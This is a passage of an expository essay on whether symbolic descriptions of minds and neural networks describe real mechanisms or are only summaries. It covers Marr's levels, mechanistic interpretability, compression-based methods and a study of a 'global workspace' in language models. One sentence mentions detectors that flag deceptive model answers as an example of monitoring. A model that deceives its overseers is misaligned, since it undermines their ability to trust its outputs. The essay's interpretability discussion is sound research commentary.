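# Symbolic descriptions of minds and neural networks: useful summaries or literal mechanisms?

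## Two ways to read a symbolic description

A symbolic description is an account of a system in terms of discrete elements and rules for combining them. In a grammar, for example, the elements are words, sorted into classes such as noun and verb, and the rules determine which strings of words make a sentence. Computer programs and logic circuits are symbolic descriptions too. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trace the practice of describing thought and language this way back to Pāṇini's theories of language around 500 BCE and Aristotle's logic around 350 BCE. Cognitive scientists still use rules, programs and probability calculations to explain what people do. Researchers now write similar accounts of artificial neural networks, the systems behind present-day AI, which compute with long lists of numbers and contain nothing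 that looks like a symbol.

A symbolic description can be a summary of what a system does, short enough to help explain and predict its behavior. It can also be a claim that parts inside the system do what the rules describe. The wording is the same in both cases, so it is easy to move from the first reading to the second without noticing. A very simple machine is enough to show the difference.

### Two adding machines

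Two machines could add whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. The carrying machine adds the way children learn to at school. It adds the two units digits. If the result is ten or more, it keeps the last digit and flips an internal switch, the carry, from 0 to 1. Then it adds the tens digits and the carry, and displays the result. The table machine stores all 10,000 pairs of numbers with their sums. It finds the pair the user typed and displays the stored answer without doing any arithmetic.

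With the cases shut, nobody could tell which machine is which. The carry procedure, written as a rule, predicts every output of both and is much shorter than a list of ten thousand sums, which is a good reason to use it for either machine.

Suppose an engineer opens both machines and types 23 + 45. In the carrying machine, the units give 3 + 5 = 8, the carry stays at 0, the tens give 2 + 4 + 0 = 6, and the display shows 68. If she holds the carry at 1 before the tens are added, they give 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 and the display shows 78, as the rule requires for a carry of 1. The table machine has no carry to hold. She could overwrite the stored answer with 78, but that would change one sum and leave the other 9,999 alone. She could redirect the machine to the entry for 33 + 45, but that would amount to giving it a different sum. An observer can still work out the carry for any two numbers, but no state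 inside the table machine represents it and no output depends on it.

Setting an inner state from outside to see what changes downstream is called an intervention. Interventions can distinguish the machines here, even though typing in any number of sums would not. Kanai and Ma (2026) face the same problem in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They had earlier defined a system's states only by how it would respond to every possible sequence of future inputs. Under that definition, a lookup table and a working mechanism with the same complete behaviour are the same machine. They need to tell the two apart for a theory of consciousness, so they also compare systems by internal interventions and internal readings.

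An explanatory abstraction is a description that leaves out detail in order to explain or predict, regardless of what it claims about inner parts. A mechanistic commitment is the claim that parts of a description correspond to parts of the system that play the causal roles described. The carry rule is a good explanatory abstraction of both machines. Saying that there is a carry inside is a mechanistic commitment, which is true of the carrying machine but false of the table machine, even though the table machine also gets every sum right. A correct mechanistic account can also be an abstraction. The carry rule correctly describes the carrying machine's mechanism while leaving out what the switch is made of and how fast it moves.

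*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether mechanistic explanations of networks are unique, describes what the commitment involves: a satisfactory explanation needs both a "what" and a "where". The "what" is an algorithm that approximates the system's behaviour and tracks its inner computation, and the "where" is that algorithm's location in the system. For the carrying machine, the "where" is easy to give because we can point to the switch.

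We can therefore ask of any symbolic description whether it fits the system's outputs, whether its parts exist inside the system, and whether it holds on new inputs. For the first two questions, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the network's inner states.

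Real parts don't guarantee success on new inputs. If both machines had a wider keypad and were given 123 + 456, the table machine would fail because it has no entry for that sum. The carrying machine would give 579 if its design repeats the same step for each further column. If it has hardware for only two columns, it would fail too, even though its carry is real. A description can also predict answers on new inputs without matching the machine's parts. A third machine could drop 123 one-gram beads onto a scale, then 456 more, and display the weight. The carry rule would predict its answers on every new sum up to the scale's limit, although the machine has no carry anywhere. Success on new inputs is therefore evidence about what is inside a machine, sometimes strong evidence, but it can't replace examining the parts.

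### Marr's levels

Cognitive science's standard vocabulary for sorting out such claims comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In his book *Vision* (1982), he uses the adding machine in a supermarket cash register as an example and argues that we have to understand it at three levels.

The computational level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles affects the total, and that returning an item cancels its price. Marr points out that these conditions define addition mathematically. The algorithmic level covers how the numbers are represented and what procedure works on that representation. Marr's example uses Arabic numerals, added from the right, with a carry whenever a column exceeds 9. The implementation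 level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, here wires and transistors. A child who adds on paper may be using the same algorithm as the register, in very different material.

The carrying machine and the table machine produce the same sums by different procedures, so they agree at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic level. Two carrying machines, one made of brass wheels and the other of transistors, would differ only in implementation. As a summary, the carry rule only has to give the correct sums. Reading it as a mechanism adds a claim about the algorithm, which requires something in the implementation to serve as the carry.

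A claim at the algorithmic level also has to name its representation. "The machine carries," for example, can't be tested until we know whether the machine adds in decimal or binary. Marr notes that pocket calculators usually work on decimal digits directly, whereas general-purpose computers convert to binary and back. Adding 23 and 45 requires no carries in decimal but six in binary (10111 + 101101).

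The same formalism can describe the problem people solve or the process they use to solve it, so a reader can't tell from the formalism alone which one an author means. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about logic and about Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Formal logic can specify the right answers to a reasoning problem, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps people go through. Bayes' rule can specify the best possible inference, or a procedure in which people weigh hypotheses against each other. Even when people's answers agree with the formula, they may not be computing it, because a quite different process may approximate the solution well.

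Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to AI systems in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, but concede that other authors divide the levels differently and that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The scheme is still useful for finding the source of disagreements. For example, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), much of the confusion over whether different networks learn to add in the same way came from comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction.

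### What a neural network contains

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit has a number called its activation. The unit computes it by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight of its link, adding the products, and passing the total through a fixed function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. With that function, incoming activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and 3 give a total of 4 and an activation of 4. If the second weight is −3 instead, the total is −2 and the activation is 0. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The activations of a layer, taken in order, form a vector, which can be treated as a list of numbers or as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

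A neural network gets its weights from training, not from a programmer. Training starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

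A language model is a network that has gone through this process on text, learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which keeps a vector for each token and adds to it at every layer. Components called attention heads move information between positions in the text, and blocks of ordinary units transform the vector at each position.

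McCoy and colleagues show how far a network's representation is from symbols by presenting the same sentence as a grammarian's tree of words and as a network's vector, which begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763. If a network of this kind learned to add by carrying, no component inside it would be labeled "carry", and the carry might not even have its own unit. Barez and colleagues report that single units often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions in the space of activations that each stand for one thing.

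This makes intervention harder than it was in the carrying machine, because nobody knows in advance which activations would represent a carry of 1. Researchers usually get them from the network itself. They run it on 27 + 45, where the units do produce a carry, and record the activations at the suspected place. Then they run it on 23 + 45 and paste in the recorded values. If the place holds only the carry, the output should change from 68 to 78. If it holds the complete answer to the earlier sum, the output should be 72. If the rest of the network doesn't use that place, the output will stay at 68. In an interchange intervention like this one, the researcher replaces an inner state with the value it takes on a different input, then checks whether the output changes as the description predicts. The basic technique of swapping activations in this way is commonly called activation patching.

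### Opening a network, watching a mind

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain how a trained network turns inputs into outputs by studying what happens in between. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. Interventions are needed because a correlation between an activation and some property of the input doesn't show that the network uses the activation. The result is often a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them that together account for some behaviour.

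Griffiths and colleagues describe a well-known circuit that helps a model complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some components detect that one name has occurred twice, others inhibit the repeated name, and others copy from the text. A good deal of evidence supports this symbolic description of the model's inner parts, but the description works less well on new inputs, because small changes in a sentence's syntax break the circuit.

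Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers who study neural networks can read every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and intervene at any point with arbitrary precision. In Marr's terms, these researchers know nearly everything about the implementation but don't know the algorithm.

Cognitive modelling starts from the opposite position. A cognitive modeller writes down a formal account of a mental ability, uses it to predict what people will do in an experiment, and compares the predictions with the results. The evidence is mostly behaviour, such as answers, errors, reaction times, and judgments of how similar two things are. In a classic case recalled by Ku and colleagues, people are quicker to confirm that a canary can sing than that it can fly. Psychologists explained the difference by supposing that memory is a network of linked concepts, in which singing attaches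 directly to "canary" but flying attaches to "bird", one link further away. One can read the diagram of links as a compact summary of reaction times, or as a claim that something in the head crosses two links instead of one. The reaction times support the summary directly, but support the claim about crossing links only by inference.

Such inferences are sometimes possible, as the adding machines show. Suppose the switch in the carrying machine wears out and sticks at 0. The machine then gives an answer that is wrong by exactly ten for the 4,500 sums, out of 10,000, whose units digits add up to ten or more. A damaged cell in the table machine affects only one sum. Someone who could see only the display could therefore make a fair guess at which machine had broken. Marr relied on this kind of reasoning. He wrote that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed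 to their limits, and evidence from perceptual experiments persuaded him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. They did not change their theory of what the brain had to compute.

The difference in access between the two fields is one of degree. Neuroscientists can use light to control chosen neurons in animals, a technique called optogenetics, and Ku and colleagues mention experiments that implanted false memories by manipulating particular groups of neurons. Griffiths and colleagues note that causal interventions on representations are impractical in humans. Many of the leading language models are closed, with weights that only the company can inspect, so outsiders, like psychologists, must rely on behaviour. Behaviour can still rule out a description. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4,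 a closed model from OpenAI, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. A procedure that went through the list keeping a tally should not do so much worse at 29, so the outputs alone rule out that description.

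## What a mechanistic claim commits its author to

An author who reads a symbolic description as a mechanism claims that its variables correspond to parts or states of the system, that those states take the values the description gives them on the inputs it covers, and that they affect one another as its rules require. The switch in the carrying machine meets all three conditions. An author can also make this claim about only part of a description. For example, an engineer can claim that a machine has a carry without saying how it adds two digits, which it might do by counting up or by looking up the answer in a table of a hundred sums.

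### The mapping requirement

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver make this kind of correspondence a condition on explanation. The variables of an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or organizational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. A model that reveals only some of the causal structure explains the phenomenon only partially. By this standard, the carry rule explains the carrying machine's sums but only predicts the table machine's.

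One can accept the mapping as a definition of a mechanistic claim and still doubt that every explanation needs it. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf expresses this doubt in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, but he starts from Craver's own scale for grading models. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained guess at parts that might produce the phenomenon. Weiskopf's example is early computer simulations of vision, which compared and joined symbols, though nobody had to believe that the visual system does so. A how-actually model describes the real components and their organization, and how-plausibly models lie in between.

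Weiskopf argues that the scale from how-possibly to how-actually models measures the evidence for a model rather than its truth, since an early guess might happen to be true. While the adding machines' cases are shut, "it carries" and "it looks the answer up" are both how-possibly models. A run of answers wrong by exactly ten makes carrying more plausible, and opening the case confirms it, but "it carries" was true from the start.

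Craver also grades models by completeness, from sketches to complete models. A sketch has gaps, which its author often covers with filler words such as "control", "regulate" or "process". Weiskopf objects that this scale confuses how finely a model divides the system (its grain) with whether the parts it names are there (its correctness). For example, describing the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, as three connected regions is coarser than describing it as many layers and cell types, but it isn't wrong.

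### Explaining without parts

Weiskopf's main case against the mapping requirement uses a kind of explanation that the philosopher Robert Cummins described in 1983. Cummins explains what a system can do by breaking the ability down into simpler abilities of the same system, without assigning them to parts. For example, an afterimage projected onto a wall seems to shrink as the viewer walks toward the wall. Cummins breaks this down into the abilities to determine whether an object is present, how large its retinal image is and how far away it is, and to compute an apparent size from the last two. A flowchart connects these abilities but doesn't show where in the brain any of them is.

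As Weiskopf reconstructs it, Craver objects that without components, nothing distinguishes a good analysis from a guess, so the flowchart either redescribes the ability or remains a how-possibly model, which shows only how the ability could work. Weiskopf replies that evidence can distinguish them. If a psychologist analyzes a child's ability to do division as a combination of the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add, she needs independent evidence that the child has those abilities, and she may discover that the child does division in some other way.

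This reply works, but it requires more evidence than it may seem to. The table machine can add single digits, since 3 + 5 is among its entries, yet it doesn't use that ability when it adds 23 and 45. A psychologist therefore has to show that people use the simpler abilities when they exercise the larger one. Errors and reaction times can sometimes show this. When they do, it seems unreasonable to deny that the analysis explains something just because nobody has located the parts. The analysis still isn't an account of located parts, and Weiskopf doesn't present it as one.

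In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defend abstract models from the mechanists' side. They argue that biologists often describe a mechanism best by ignoring most facts about its components and keeping the pattern of causal connections. In a small gene circuit, for example, gene A might switch on gene B, while gene C needs the products of both. A short burst of A ends before enough of B's product has built up, so C stays off, while a long burst turns C on. The circuit filters out brief signals, whichever molecules are involved. This account omits nearly all the chemistry, but it would be false of a cell in which A did not act on B.

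Weiskopf defends explanations that don't map to parts, while Levy and Bechtel defend mappings with very little detail. People who want to avoid a mechanistic commitment sometimes appeal to Levy and Bechtel's point when they need Weiskopf's.

### "It's only an abstraction"

The appeal usually comes up when someone asks whether the parts in a model are real, and its author answers that the model is only an abstraction. Spelled out, the argument runs:

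1. This description leaves out detail about the system's parts.
2. Anyone who leaves out detail about a system's parts makes no claim about those parts.
3. A mechanistic claim is a claim about parts.
4. So the author of this description makes no mechanistic claim.

The first premise is true of every useful description, and the third follows from the definition. The second is false, because an engineer who omits what the carry switch is made of still claims that there is a switch. Williams and Drayson's *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* makes the related point that leaving out details doesn't entail saying anything false. It contrasts omission with idealization, in which a modeller deliberately misdescribes something, for instance by treating a surface as frictionless.

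One could repair the second premise by restricting it to authors who leave out everything about the parts, including whether they exist. But the argument then needs an equally strong first premise, and for most models that premise is the point in dispute. The carry rule satisfies it only if its author says that the carry is a convenient step on paper with no counterpart in the machine, and the rule is equally abstract whether or not the author says this.

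A description can also be detailed without being mechanistic. A printout of all ten thousand sums is far more detailed than the carry rule but contains no mechanism.

Readers can often judge what authors are committed to more easily from their predictions than from their disclaimers. Someone who treats the carry as just a convenient description has no reason to expect a worn part to make 4,500 sums each wrong by ten. An author who predicts this is assuming that the carry is a real step in the mechanism, even if they deny it in the paper's limitations section.

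### Two distinctions, four positions

Williams and Drayson discuss a similar confusion about models that use Bayes' rule. A black-box model relates a system's inputs to its outputs without describing the processes in between, while a mechanistic model describes those processes. Philosophers often call black-box models instrumentalist, meaning tools for prediction that no one has to believe, and mechanistic models realist, meaning approximately true of the system. Williams and Drayson argue that these distinctions are independent, because what a model describes is a separate question from whether its author believes it.

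| | Instrumentalist: a tool | Realist: approximately true |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | An analyst forecasts share prices with Bayes' rule and drops it when another formula forecasts better. | A psychologist holds that people's judgments really are close to optimal for their situation, and that this explains the judgments, whatever process produces them. |
| **Mechanistic** | An astronomer calculates planetary positions from a moving Earth without believing that the Earth moves. | A neuroscientist holds that the nervous system carries probabilities and updates them roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. |

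Copernicus's 1543 book described the arrangement of the Sun and planets behind what we see in the sky. Andreas Osiander added an unsigned preface that told readers to use this arrangement as an aid to calculation, without believing it.

The realist black-box position is harder to defend. Williams and Drayson support it with a criterion from the philosopher Stathis Psillos, on which something is real if positing it is indispensable to explaining well-founded phenomena, even if it isn't a concrete part or a cause. They point to biology, where the best explanation of why some cicadas have prime-numbered life cycles is that such cycles seldom coincide with those of other creatures. That explains the number without describing how a cicada counts the years. A reader who thinks that only causes explain will probably say that natural selection, a cause outside the cicada, made the cycles prime. Either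 way, the claim that prime cycles are optimal does more than predict. Whether the same is true of Bayesian models of human judgment is a separate dispute.

An author makes a mechanistic commitment in only one of the four cells, the mechanistic and realist one. They can avoid that cell by saying nothing about inner parts, or by describing them without believing they are real.

### What interpretability researchers mean by "mechanistic"

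Researchers who study neural networks inherited the word "mechanistic" without a settled meaning. *Mechanistic?*, a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, traces the word's history and identifies four uses. The narrow technical use covers work that explains a network through its causal mechanisms, while the broad technical use covers any study of a network's internals. In the two cultural uses, the word refers either to work from the community that took "mechanistic interpretability" as its name or to almost any interpretability research on language models. Only the narrow technical use implies a mapping requirement, so a paper can be mechanistic in the other three senses without establishing that the network uses what its authors found.

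Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a strict version, applying their standard of explanatory faithfulness layer by layer. The activations that an explanation implies at each layer should closely match the network's own, so the explanation's stages have to be "locatable" in the layers. This gives Kaplan and Craver's "components" definite locations. The standard is hard to apply to symbolic descriptions, because a statement such as "the carry is 1" has to be translated into activations before anyone can compare it with a layer. A network may also spread one step of a rule over several layers or do two steps in one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require mechanistic interpretability to give causal explanations, which a match in activations alone doesn't provide.

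In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering of networks as their guiding aim. They proposed to judge work by measurable progress on problems that matter for safety, and to try simple methods before elaborate ones. This is a reasonable way to choose projects. A detector that reliably flags deceptive answers is useful even if the network doesn't use the signal that the detector reads. But the detector's success doesn't establish a mechanism. Researchers who say it shows *how the network deceives* are making a mechanistic claim again, and they have to show that the network uses that signal to produce deceptive answers.

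### A test case: the global workspace

A claim made by Anthropic researchers in July 2026 shows how much can depend on such definitions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports that the company's Claude models contain something like the "global workspace" that one theory attributes to the human brain. According to that theory, many specialized processors work in parallel outside awareness. Information competes to enter a shared workspace, which admits only a small amount at a time and broadcasts it to all the processors. This makes the information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

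The Jacobian lens is a tool for finding representations that a model is ready to put into words. It measures how a small change in the activations at a given layer would alter the final vectors, from which the network computes its scores for each possible next token. In symbols, the lens for layer ℓ is a matrix J, the average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), where h(ℓ, t) is the network's vector at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. Averaging over a thousand prompts filters out effects peculiar to one context. The resulting matrix gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The "J-space" is the set of activations that combine a few of these directions, typically no more than 25.

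Saying that a language model has a "workspace" can commit an author to claims of different strengths. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three. The weakest is that some representations are privileged, in that the model can report them and reason with them. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared machinery governing what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including specialized modules that all receive what the stream broadcasts.

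The experiments test the weakest claim thoroughly. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer became 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The "spider" direction might partly encode "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also tried swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network, by about 17% of its depth.

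A further experiment tested whether the J-space is privileged or just one of many places where the concept could have the same effect. The researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer on 61% of trials, against 28% for the remainder. When they also held the J-space fixed, so that the concept could not re-enter it further along, swapping the remainder changed the answer on only 6% of trials. A mapping claim needs this kind of evidence because it shows which part of the activation the answer depends on.

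Another result shows why reading activations is not enough. A model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text, or spot an intruding sentence in another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the answers to the first two tasks, with the author changing from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and spotted the intruding sentence. Someone relying on the readout alone would have concluded that the J-space played a role in all four tasks.

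The evidence for broadcast is more mixed. If many circuits read the same representation, then replacing France with China in it should change the capital, the language and the continent together. That worked in the researchers' example, but the exchange succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, or 101 at double strength. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was weak in the lens, especially for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them there in directions that don't align with single tokens, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

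Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the strongest J-space directions all at once. Under the heaviest suppression, accuracy fell to near zero on the two-step questions but barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Anthropic told general readers that Claude, without its J-space, "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That overstates the result, because under suppression the model solved mathematics problems much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

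The best evidence for a unified stream comes from attention heads. The researchers disabled the 1% of heads in the middle layers that most strongly and faithfully copy J-space directions from one token to another. The model's rate of reporting a concept planted in its activations dropped from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads in the same layers caused no such drop. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive. The scores are averages, so the heads might serve only parts of the J-space. They also point out that the lens selects directions for their influence on future output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the network even if they have little else in common.

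Gurnee and colleagues explicitly decline to make most of the strongest claim. They report no self-contained modules, and the broadcast they find runs forward through the layers, whereas the brain's runs through recurrent loops. They have partial evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They fed the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Early layers tracked the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations settled near one country or the other and switched sharply when the proportions crossed a threshold.

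Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, asked for a test of this kind in the first draft of *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They welcome the result but say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". In the brain, ignition also amplifies the circuits that first extracted the information, but a single pass through a transformer has no route back to its earlier layers. They also expect the brain to use dedicated neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. They consider that difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have conscious processing. In Marr's terms, they allow the implementation to vary, so the comparison depends on the algorithm.

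The largest gap at that level is how contents enter the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues show that what the model is asked affects what the J-space contains. When they asked it to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. They say they have not identified what puts it there. For now, "entry" is a filler word of the kind Craver describes, and a theory in which contents compete for a limited workspace needs to replace it with a mechanism.

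## Descriptions as compression

The carry rule is a good summary of both adding machines partly because it is much shorter than a list of their sums. Perhaps shortness can also show when a description is true of the mechanism. To examine that idea, we need a measure of length, and the usual one is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to send the description to someone else.

### Counting the bits

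Suppose someone has a complete record of a machine's answers and wants to send it to a friend. She can send a model, meaning any rule or table that generates answers, and then correct the model wherever it is wrong. The description length is the total:

L(model) + L(data given model)

The minimum description length principle is to prefer the model that minimizes L(model) + L(data given model). L(model) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(data given model) is the number needed to correct its errors. A crude rule is short but needs many corrections, and extending it to cover every quirk eliminates the corrections but makes the rule long.

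The machines' sums run from 0 to 198, so each takes 8 bits, enough to distinguish 256 values. A table of 10,000 sums takes 80,000 bits and needs no corrections. The carry procedure needs the 100 sums of two single digits, at 5 bits each, plus instructions for working through the columns. If the instructions take 100 bits, the whole procedure takes 600 bits. The instructions might take more or fewer bits in another language, but no sensible choice of language would bring the total near 80,000.

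Suppose faults make the machine give 20 wrong answers. Each correction takes 14 bits to identify one of the 10,000 sums and 8 bits to record the answer the machine displays. Twenty corrections add 440 bits, for a total of 1,040, so the carry rule with its corrections is still far shorter than the table.

The carrying machine and the table machine give the same answers, so all these figures are the same for both. We therefore can't tell which mechanism a machine uses by compressing its outputs alone.

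The figures differ if the record also covers what happens when parts break. Correcting the 4,500 errors from a stuck carry switch one by one would take 99,000 bits, more than the whole table, but adding "the carry stays at 0" to the rule takes perhaps ten bits. This addition would not describe the effect of any single-cell fault in the table machine. So it matters a great deal which data a short description compresses.

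### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if the data containing it can be compressed, meaning that some description of the data is shorter than the bit-by-bit record, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of black and white bars made of 900 dots, some of them flipped at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, sending the rule for the bars and the positions of the nine wrong dots, at 10 bits each, saves most of those bits. If each dot has an even chance of being flipped, the bars disappear and the picture can't be compressed.

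Dennett also imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same data and accept different amounts of noise. Suppose the data are 900 dots, recorded at one bit each, and correcting a wrong dot takes 10 bits. Jones has a simple 50-bit rule that gets 40 dots wrong, so his description takes 50 + 400 = 450 bits. Brown has a more complicated 250-bit rule that gets 20 dots wrong, so his description takes 250 + 200 = 450 bits. Both descriptions are half the length of the original record, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test, even though the rules disagree about some of the dots.

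The tie would break if there were more dots and the error rates stayed the same. With 9,000 dots, each correction takes 14 bits, and Jones needs 5,650 bits in total to Brown's 3,050. The gap opens because more data requires more corrections but not a longer rule. Brown's description is now the better one under the minimum description length principle. Jones's pattern is still real by Dennett's test, though, because that test is pass or fail and his description is still shorter than the record.

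A realist will object that some process produced the dots, and that at most one of the two rules describes it. Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs, and the realist he had in mind on that subject was the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that we can predict people by attributing beliefs to them because beliefs are things in the head whose structure causes behavior. Dennett replied that a pattern in behavior can be reliable even if the process behind it has no matching parts. He accepted that two ways of attributing beliefs to someone might both predict well but sometimes disagree, with no deeper fact to make one of them correct.

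This answer is reasonable for patterns, but it doesn't show that a pattern is a mechanism. On Dennett's view, the carry rule describes a real pattern in the table machine's answers, but here there is a deeper fact, because anyone who opens the machine will find no carrying step. Dennett's position therefore belongs with realism about black-box models and is most attractive where nobody can look inside. Interpretability researchers can look inside neural networks, so they have tried compressing things other than outputs.

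### Compressing activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is called a "feature" and has a fixed vector in a dictionary. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each active feature's vector by its number and adding the results. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike many single units, will stand for just one thing, such as French text.

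Researchers have usually preferred the autoencoder with the fewest active features among those that rebuild the activations equally well. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the one with the shortest description instead. Specifying which features are active for a token, and how strongly, takes about L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, B the bits per strength, and D the number of features in the dictionary. For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, L₀ is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

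The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible 128-token text, so that only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this, which looks like a mistake. It multiplies the 7 bits for strength by the 1,999 bits needed to pick out the feature, whereas their formula adds them. The formula gives 2,006 bits, which is longer than 1,405 but shorter than sending the activations directly. A better reason to reject this dictionary is its length. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave L(model) out of the comparison because the sender transmits the dictionary only once. That's fair for a dictionary of 25,000 features, which takes about 134 million bits if each entry in the feature vectors also takes 7 bits. The savings exceed that after roughly 34,000 tokens. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text would never save enough bits to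 make up for its length.

The GPT-2 autoencoder's 1,405-bit description also loses some information, since it accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that reconstructed images of handwritten digits with the same error. Those with very few active features had in effect memorised whole digits, and those with many had learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an autoencoder between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

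Description length also gives a reason not to keep adding features. Suppose one feature stands for French text and another for legal text, and each is active on a tenth of tokens, independently of the other. Stating whether each is active takes 0.938 bits per token on average. Replacing them with three features, for legal text in French, other French text and other legal text, would reduce the average number active at once, so a sparsity criterion always favors the split, but the description grows to 0.954 bits. If the two topics nearly always occurred together, the split would give the shorter description, and a separate feature for legal text in French would be worth having.

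*Structuring Sparsity*, a 2026 paper on vision networks, uses the same principle to examine whether a concept needs one direction or several. It compares ordinary autoencoders with a design that switches features on in blocks. Naming 30 active features out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits, but if the features come in blocks of three, naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78. Blocks of two to four features gave the shortest descriptions of the activations.

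None of these results shows that the network uses the features, since a feature can compress activations well by tracking something that later layers don't use. A short code also isn't always an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey therefore also require that people can understand each feature separately, and that the explanation of several features together is just the sum of their separate explanations.

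### Compressing the weights in use

A network uses its weights to compute its activations. A newer family of methods looks for a short description of the weights that the network needs for each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) derived its training objective from minimum description length. It splits the weights into components so that the ones used on any single run take as few bits as possible to describe. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published later that year, kept the same aims but used a more scalable procedure.

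*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, the first in this line to decompose a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of components that each read one direction in the incoming activations and write one direction in the output. A second network learns to predict which components matter for each token. Training reduces the number of components that matter while keeping the language model's output the same when the others are removed.

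It isn't enough for the output to stay the same when *all* the unimportant components are removed together. Bushnaq and colleagues show why with a fake decomposition that has one component for each input. Each component produces the right output for its input and is marked as important only there. Together, the components reproduce everything the network does, but they can be built without looking inside it. This is the table machine again, and like the one-feature-per-text dictionary, it seems short only because the count covers what each input uses and leaves out the length of the whole table.

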